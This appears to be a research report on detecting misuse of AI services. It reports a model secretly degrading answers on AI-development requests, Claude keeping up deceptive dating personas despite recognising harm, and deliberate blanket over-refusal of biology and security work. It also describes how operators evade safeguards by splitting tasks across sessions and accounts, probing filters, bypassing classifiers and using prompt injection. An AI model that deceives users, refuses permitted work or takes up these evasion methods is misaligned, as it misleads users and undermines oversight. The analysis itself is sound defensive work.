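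The team tested this on cybersecurity exercises that an AI system had divided among many accounts. The grouped monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than the same language model did when it judged each account's conversation separately. The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large provider would have far more harmless conversations for every harmful one, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

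### The harm window

A flag prevents harm only if it comes in time, so Pramod and colleagues also measured when monitors raised their first flag. They produced about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used prompted language models and three used guard models. In each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window". It opens at message *E*, when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at message *X*, when the agent carries out the final goal. If a monitor's first flag comes at message *t*, it earns credit only when

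*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*

In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25, which opens the window in which a flag counts as on time. It then collects passwords, logs in to a company's system and, at message 68, emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 14 counts as too early and one at message 71 as too late. The typical window for split tasks was ten messages long.

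The table shows results for four monitors that used Gemma 4, each limited to flagging 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The overall intent of the conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
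| Suspicious quotations picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. This is possible because AUC depends only on the highest score in each transcript, wherever it occurs. A monitor that flagged every harmful transcript at the first message, and never flagged a harmless one, would have a perfect AUC but get no credit for timing.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and no more than 3% of harmful transcripts got their first flag too late. Some flags were early because the monitor of overall intent also scores the user's messages and often flags a request just before the agent acts on it, one message before the window opens. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its credit rose from 17% to 41%.

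Many of the other early flags were reasonable. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials. Two more flagged actions that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and only one had no basis. A bank would want a fraudulent notice stopped before the agent sends it. The low scores therefore partly reflect a strict definition of when harm begins. That definition is also hard to apply consistently. A language model marked where each window opened, and when another company's model did the same for 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in only 27.

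In another respect, the table is too favourable, because it uses whichever threshold gave each monitor the best timing on the test transcripts. When the researchers set thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the figure for the monitor of quotations fell from 50% to 38%, and the figure for the monitor of actions fell from 43% to 21%.

Pramod and colleagues also created transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through a harmful task. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors of its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts with most models. The monitor of overall intent usually flagged more than 80%, and it often treated the refusal as evidence because a refusal has to mention the harmful task, such as fraud. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider watching accounts might disagree, since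 the user still made the request.

### Judging actions instead of text

The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. In 1,881 transcripts the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and in 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

The monitor of overall intent had an AUC of 0.52 on these transcripts, barely better than guessing. When Pramod and colleagues asked about the agent's latest action instead, AUC rose to 0.985, and 95% of first flags fell in the harm window. Even the harmless transcripts contain the malicious instruction, so a monitor that reacts to malicious text will react to both groups, which differ only in what the agent does next. Guard models, which look for harmful subject matter, had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.63.

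This test therefore shows that text monitors cannot tell a successful injection from a failed one. It does not show that they would miss injections in ordinary traffic, because every test transcript contains one. But a company that wants to stop an agent from sending out its files needs to know whether an injection succeeded. Judging actions also lowered AUC on split tasks by only 0.008, so it is the better general choice for agents.

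### How far the results carry over

The studies allowed very different numbers of false positives, and they counted them in different units.

| Study | History used | Main result | Cost in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | An account's 30 most suspicious prompts | AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for single prompts | Over 80% of flags wrong at 90% recall |
| Chen and colleagues' prompts, as run by Pramod and colleagues | User requests and tool results so far | 93–95% recall for five of nine prompts | Up to 10% of conversations |
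| Sun and colleagues | Stored requests from all users | Recall above 76% | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Pramod and colleagues, judging actions | The whole conversation | 94% recall, with 43% of first flags in the harm window | Up to 10% of conversations |

TwinGate's rate looks at least 50 times lower than the 10% in the other tests, but part of the difference comes from the unit. If a harmless task takes seven requests and each has a 0.2% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is

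1 − 0.998⁷ ≈ 1.4%

That is still much lower than 10%, though TwinGate also catches fewer harmful tasks. The high recall figures depended on the 10% limit. Pramod and colleagues also tried a 2% limit on their three main monitors, for split tasks and for injections, and in five of the six cases no threshold could meet it. A provider that cannot accept flagging one harmless conversation in ten has little evidence that these monitors would work for it.

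Language models also wrote most of the test material. Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages and the results of their tool calls in the split-task transcripts, and it was also the main monitor. Other monitors gave similar results, but they read the same transcripts. Sun and colleagues sensibly had the same three models divide harmless and harmful tasks, so that writing style would not reveal which tasks were harmful. However, they discarded any harmless request that Llama Guard had flagged, which removed many of the borderline requests that cause false alarms in practice.

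Thresholds chosen on artificial data can fail on ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set thresholds for three detectors on its own test, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. Two detectors flagged none, and the third flagged 11.6% or 20%, depending on which version of the test was used to set its threshold.

Harmful tasks were also far more common in these tests than they are likely to be in real use. They made up half of Chen and colleagues' agent tasks and about 1% of the tasks and separate queries in TwinGate's data. This difference does not directly affect recall or the false positive rate. But a system that compares each request with everyone else's may have a higher false positive rate as traffic grows, because a larger database creates more chances for an accidental match. Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate's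 speed with up to 7 million stored requests but measured its accuracy on only about 360,000.

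## What has monitoring caught in deployed services, and how soon?

Unlike researchers running an experiment, providers don't know in advance which users are misusing a model. Most public evidence of how well they detect misuse comes from threat reports, in which they describe operations they have shut down. The most detailed recent one is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases show that monitoring and investigation can expose large operations whose individual requests look ordinary. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly misuse is detected, because providers rarely disclose when it began and when they first noticed it.

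### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Qwen3Guard. The operators used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

The volume may have been one signal. Another may have been the layout of Claude's answers, which was always the same because the operators' software added the same instruction to every request. Anthropic does not disclose which clue it noticed first. It generally looks for irregular activity and for account data that point to proxy services, which resell access to people the company does not serve. It also runs classifiers built to recognise this kind of copying.

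A limit on each account's requests would have been a poor substitute. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged roughly 860 exchanges per account per day, which is a lot for one person but not for a business that runs AI agents. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual unless someone linked the accounts.

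Filters had stopped some of the copying. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the developer based a larger campaign on the ones that succeeded. A record of the rejected requests would have given some warning of that campaign.

Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group. The company now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation so it can ban them together. That should leave an operator with fewer spare accounts, but a campaign may run longer while investigators work out who is behind it.

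The counts and the attribution come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. However, Google has reported similar attacks on its own models. According to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), one of these attacks used more than 100 million prompts, and attackers spread their queries over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts.

### Fake news in fixed batches

One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Each time, a custom program requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. A newspaper might well ask for 15 headlines, but it has little reason to make the same request 100 times from 29 accounts.

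Anthropic traced a larger operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. One account supplied about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Every prompt specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. The operation also rewrote individual stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. A reader who saw only one version would see an ordinary slanted article, and would have to compare both to learn that the writer had no view of their own.

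Investigations uncovered both operations, and Anthropic built automatic detection around each operator's habits only afterwards. Anthropic does not claim that the fixed output formats exposed either operation, and these cases don't show that they would have. Output format may therefore work best for recognising an operator who returns.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier influence-for-hire operation that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. A decision to like a post contains no propaganda, so a content filter would have had little to flag. Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers with exposing this operation and the others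 it published at the same time. By then the fake accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones.

### A deception outside the conversation

A Chinese studio's network of more than 20 dating apps is the clearest example of harm that could not be seen in any single exchange. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas and about 2.36 million messages, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Users paid for further messages after using up a quota. Because Claude could not make video calls, the studio also hired real people to make them, to convince users that the other profiles were real too.

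The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still answered as the persona. A stricter model might have refused in those cases. A filter that blocked every such persona would also have blocked honest role-play apps.

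Anthropic does not disclose what first drew its attention to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic often shuts down for account abuse without needing to know what their customers are doing. But the studio had also used Claude to build its apps, and the studio's developer documentation described a control that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app. Together, the coding work and the chats were much better evidence of fraud than either was alone. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

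### Operators who describe their own work

In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind influence operations in Latin America. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught.

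According to one of these reports, the operators impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. After Polish media covered one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI rated the operation's impact five on a six-level scale, its first rating that high. OpenAI therefore caught the widest-reaching operation it has disclosed after politicians had reacted to it.

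Records like these are unusually revealing, but they are not always true. The operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. A provider that believed every boast would overstate the harm. A more careful group would not have described its work to the model at all.

### When a filter supplies the lead

In May 2026, a biological safety classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every exchange connected with it. The proposed research, which a military institute was to host, was meant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff investigated further because the combination of the subject and the institution worried them.

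Investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. The filter stopped a request it recognised, and its alert led investigators to a much larger group of users they could not have identified from that request alone.

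Safeguards stopped only part of the misuse in two other cases. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also spread its work over many sessions, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. Both cases are real examples of split-request misuse, but they cannot confirm the recall figures from experiments because Anthropic does not disclose how many of the split requests got through.

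A Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic found the activity through internal investigations and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

### Misuse under somebody else's name

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. For a month the hacktivist used only stolen API keys, mixing requests to Claude with those of the keys' real owners. The hacktivist breached the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 target organisations and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of data. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks.

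Stolen keys can make an account's history misleading, because most of it belongs to an honest customer. A monitor could still detect when a key normally used to answer customer questions is used to probe other companies' networks, but Anthropic does not disclose whether it found either case that way. Other providers probably face the same problem. Google's November 2026 threat report describes a trade in unauthorised access to powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

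### How long did the misuse run?

None of these accounts gives the time between the first misuse and its detection, so the table shows whatever else is known about timing. The providers also do not separate harm done before detection from harm done between detection and the ban.

| Case | Time to detection | Harm before the provider acted |
|---|---|---|
| Copying attributed to Alibaba | Not disclosed; active May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, used to train Qwen models |
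| French fake-news network | Not disclosed; sites set up in mid-2025, account banned in December 2025 or later | At least 8,913 articles, most with little audience |
| Influence-for-hire operation, 2025 | Not disclosed | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| Dating apps | Not disclosed; two weeks of activity measured | At least 25,000 people in conversation with AI personas |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Not disclosed | Public reactions from politicians |
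| Chikungunya grant application | Request blocked at once; platform's earlier use not disclosed | None from the blocked request; otherwise not disclosed |
| Weapons group in Yemen | Not disclosed | Guidance software and one rocket test |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Not disclosed; a month on stolen keys | Breaches at 14 or more organisations |

The dates sometimes give a minimum or maximum for the delay. On 11 September 2025, the French network's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic disrupted the operation in December at the earliest, so it continued for at least 11 weeks after public evidence of coordination appeared. Anthropic describes the disruption as early, which is fair if judged by the size of the audience. A Russian group began writing software for attack drones in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned its accounts by the end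 of August, so the delay was at most three and a half months.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of misuse. A fake news site needs months to build a readership, so a ban after ten weeks can prevent most of the harm. Data theft is much faster. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that analyses each day's logs overnight would often be too late to stop such an attack, although it could prevent the next one.

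Some harm also continues after a ban. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Closing the consultant's account ended Claude's part in the engineering, but the platform kept running because it uses local computers and a local model.

### Who noticed first?

A published case does not always show that the provider's monitoring worked. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations and how it found each one. It credits its internal detections with finding two and its investigations with finding five, including the French network. Outside tips led it to the other two. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about a network in Kenya whose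 operators had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

The categories overlap, since an automatic flag can start an investigation. Still, Anthropic either missed at least two of the nine operations until somebody else noticed them or did not yet consider them serious enough to act on. The Kenyan operator used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 posts, a regular pattern that a monitor could in principle have found.

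Outsiders often have better evidence because the provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The strongest proof of deception was on the institute's public website. Its articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere.

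### Why outsiders cannot calculate recall

Providers have published only some of the misuse they have caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's, so a case in it may not have come from monitoring Google's own service.

Totals are more informative than selected cases, but they also leave out misuse that went undetected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That total is consistent with a recall of 50%, if another 832 accounts went undetected, or 10%, if 7,488 did. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more misuse or operators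 opening more accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, for example, belonged to one network.

### What providers would need to publish

The dates of the first known misuse, the first flag and the ban in every confirmed case would show how quickly providers detect and act on the misuse they catch. A provider could publish the median and longest delays without naming anyone. These figures would still make monitoring look faster than it is, because they would leave out undetected misuse, for which the delay is still growing.

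Recall is harder to measure, but outside tips offer a way to estimate it. The provider would have to record, for every tip, whether its own monitor had already flagged the operation. Suppose that in one year monitoring finds 200 operations, outsiders independently identify 50, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring then found 10 of the outsiders' 50, which suggests a recall of 20% and a total of about

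200 / 0.20 = 1,000 operations

This assumes that the operations outsiders find are no easier for the monitor to catch than other operations. Large, careless operations are probably easier for both outsiders and the monitor to find, so the true recall is probably below 20%.

Planted tests avoid that problem. A provider could pay testers to imitate known kinds of misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling its reviewers, and publish how many of the accounts it caught and after how many requests. The results would apply only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

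Reviewing accounts at random would also reveal unexpected kinds of misuse, but only common ones. If one account in 100,000 misuses the service, a review of 10,000 random accounts has about a 90% chance of finding none. To find ten such accounts, reviewers would have to examine about a million, nearly all belonging to people who had done nothing wrong.

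## How many legitimate users are flagged, and what does it cost?

Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor can flag far more honest users than adversaries. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small office whose machines write a million log records a day. The office suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion.

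If the software detects all 20 intrusive records and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 harmless ones, it raises about 10 false alarms, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it detects only 70% of the intrusive records, precision falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even if it detects all 20. The false positive rate matters so much because almost every record the software examines is harmless.

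Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

### Ten million accounts

Suppose an AI service has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them are used for serious misuse. A monitor with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 0.2% per account flags 76 of the 100, along with about 20,000 legitimate accounts. About 0.4% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need an average of 44 hours to find one real case.

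These are roughly the rates TwinGate achieved in its test. They are generous here because TwinGate's 0.2% was per request, and most accounts send many requests.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 adversaries, precision would rise only to 0.5%. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 3.7%.

A second check can improve precision more. Suppose another model examines every flagged account and keeps 90% of the correct flags but only 1% of the wrong ones. About 68 correct flags and 200 wrong ones would remain, so precision would be about 25%, and a small team could review all the remaining flags.

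That result assumes that the second check clears 99% of the honest accounts that the first monitor flagged. This is much harder than clearing 99% of all honest accounts, because the first monitor has already picked out the ones that look most like misuse. If the first monitor flags a security tester, the second check probably will too. The table shows how quickly precision falls if the second check clears fewer honest accounts.

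| Share of wrong flags the second check keeps | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 200 | 25% |
| 10% | 68 | 2,000 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 68 | 6,000 | 1.1% |

The second check is therefore most useful when it uses evidence the first did not, such as payment details or the customer's own explanation. Having a similar model reread the same conversations adds much less.

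Precision also depends on how common the misuse is. If one account in 100 were sending spam, the first monitor would correctly flag 76,000 accounts and wrongly flag 19,800, a precision of 79%. A provider could reasonably use this monitor to automate some of its response to spam, even though it would be useless on its own against rare weapons projects.

### Small errors over many exchanges

Filters that judge one exchange at a time have very low error rates per exchange, but regular users send a great many prompts. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest user gets at least one wrong flag in 1,000 exchanges is

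1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged real traffic, the chance would still be 39%.

In practice, wrong flags depend on what people ask about, so they are not independent. Suppose 2% of users work on sensitive subjects and get a wrong flag on 5% of their exchanges, while everybody else gets none. The average rate of wrong flags is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 exchanges each user in the 2% has about 50 of them.

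This makes a large difference to a service that suspends any account after five flags. Within 1,000 exchanges, the service would suspend about 0.4% of honest users if errors were independent, but nearly the whole 2% if they were concentrated. A service with a seemingly harmless average false positive rate can therefore become unusable for people in a particular profession.

### What a wrong flag costs

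The harm from an error depends on what the provider does after the flag.

| Response to the flag | What an honest user loses | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the answer | One answer, and some time | Mostly, if the user can rephrase or try again |
| Switches to a weaker model | Quality, perhaps without knowing | Only if somebody notices |
| Suspends the account | Work, stored conversations and sometimes colleagues' access | Usually, after an appeal |
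| Has staff read the conversations | Privacy | No |
| Reports the user to the police | Privacy, and possibly a police visit | No |

At a precision of 0.4%, the monitor flags about 260 honest users for every adversary. Switching all of them to a weaker model for one answer might be worthwhile if it prevented a grave harm, but suspending them all to stop one fraudster would be much harder to defend. At a precision of 25%, the monitor flags only three honest users for every adversary, and a temporary suspension becomes more reasonable.

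Human review reduces wrongful suspensions, but it means staff read honest people's conversations. They read those of 20,000 honest people if they carry out the second check themselves, or about 200 if a model does it first.

Another option is to delay the response to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting. Waiting suits a spam campaign better than a case where the model's next answer could be dangerous.

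### Strict safeguards on recent models

Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because it judged that the new model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

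In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches what it should, at least 85% of the original switches affected requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, such as questions about lab results.

Professional biologists benefited much less. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for drug development. Anthropic does not count these transfers as errors, because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that causes the disease. A false positive rate measured against the company's own rules would therefore leave out these researchers,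 even when their work is legitimate.

Security engineers have had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, it added a stricter classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

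According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique had produced only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the stricter classifier added little safety for its extra false alarms. But the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. The company introduced the stricter classifier as part of its response.

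Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a safeguard. Anthropic says the classifiers for its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. An employee who asks for a summary of a colleague's security report may get the weaker model because of the report's contents.

Users can at least see such a switch and complain about it. But Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5's system card, the document describing its safety tests, disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company changed the policy.

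Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The company now calls hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off. Hidden errors are also the hardest to correct, because a user who receives a poor answer has no reason to suspect a classifier.

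### Flags that follow an account

OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious activity and reroute that traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that legitimate work could be affected, including work unrelated to security. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

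Verification did not always solve the problem. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user posted logs showing that GPT-5.2 had answered requests meant for the newer model, and later wrote that it had happened again after verification. This is one person's account, but others describe similar trouble. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from May to July 2026 by security staff, infrastructure engineers and game designers. An update on 9 July caused the software to flag ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

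*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes user reports that words such as "token" or "scan" could trigger the classifier, and that the flag then affected unrelated sessions on the same account. Some of these users also could not complete the verification process. The evidence is bug reports, which show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with request-level ones, which would limit each error to one request. But a provider that stops using an account's history can't detect misuse split across several requests. It may be better to use the history for detection but restrict only the suspicious requests, at least until someone has reviewed the account.

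In a business, a mistaken flag on one user could also interrupt colleagues' work. When suspicious activity on OpenAI's API exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access to its cybersecurity models for the whole organisation, unless the organisation supplies a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict just one person, after human review and warnings. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support.

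### Bans and appeals

Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. Its latest figures are far higher than any before (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, as a share of appeals | Reversed, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
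| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic (2025) reported reversing about one in 24 appealed bans in the second half of 2024 and one in 35 in the next six months. By the first half of 2026, the reversal rate was about one in nine appealed bans. Bans had risen eightfold in six months, and reversals nearly 25-fold.

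Neither percentage gives the share of bans that were wrong. If every honest user appealed and every review were correct, the share for early 2026 would be 0.37%. If people who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those who did, it would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share probably lies between these figures, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than someone running hundreds of fraudulent accounts. But it could be higher if reviewers often reject valid appeals.

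The rise in bans is also hard to interpret. In August 2025, the only reason Anthropic gave for bans was a breach of its usage policy, which covers misuse. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have belonged to people whose only offence was their location. But the longer list of reasons already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it does not explain the later jump. None of these figures is a false positive rate for misuse detection, because Anthropic does not separate the bans by reason or publish how many honest accounts it examined.

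Other online services reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission reports that platforms in the European Union reversed 30% of 165 million appealed moderation decisions. The comparison is rough because most of those services judge public posts as well as accounts. A company with a low reversal rate may make few mistakes, or it may seldom admit them.

An appeal can also fail for procedural reasons. On 5 June 2026, a fault wrongly suspended some OpenAI accounts, according to the company's status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, and OpenAI restored the accounts (Pulsetic, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026).

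Some users continued to have trouble, apparently because of the same fault. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked why the company was still rejecting appeals, and a reply confirmed that a known issue had closed accounts by mistake. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quotes support staff as saying they could not reopen a final decision, even one made before the fix. If the quotation is accurate, an honest customer could permanently lose an account by appealing before the fix.

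In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security jobs. The recruiter doubts that a person read the appeal, but OpenAI stated in its transparency report for 2024 that human agents review appeals and usually review the individual violations that can lead to an account's closure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the recruiter was right, but the CVs are a plausible cause of the closure, since Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged CVs too often.

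### Who gets flagged more often?

The rate of false flags differs most clearly by subject, and therefore by profession. Google's probe wrongly flagged harmless cybersecurity questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. In Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms, the only harmless prompts that two platforms' input filters blocked were requests to review code, and most of those that the third platform's filter blocked were mathematics questions. A mathematics teacher would not expect a filter to mistake their questions for attacks, so providers cannot rely on common sense to predict which groups a filter will burden.

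There is less evidence about language, and it is mixed. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers in other languages than in English, though it also missed more harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation model before September 2024 had limited support for languages other than English. It reports that the replacement performs better in nine other languages than the old model did in English, but that measure combines recall and precision, so it does not measure wrongful flags separately.

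Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals aren't broken down by language, country or profession. Even if they were, appeals could hide a difference between groups, because someone who writes poor English, or who fears drawing attention to sensitive work, may be less likely to challenge a wrongful ban. To compare groups fairly, a provider would have to review a random sample of flags from each group, including those that nobody appealed.

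### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that the victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, an educator and five students. OpenAI had identified and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, but did not contact the police until after the attack. This error was the opposite of a wrongful flag, because the company found a dangerous person but did not take the further step that might have helped.

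Detection had worked at least partly. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. The Journal's sources for the debate were anonymous, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

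OpenAI's rule for police referrals required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI had not identified credible or imminent planning. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company made the rule this strict because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

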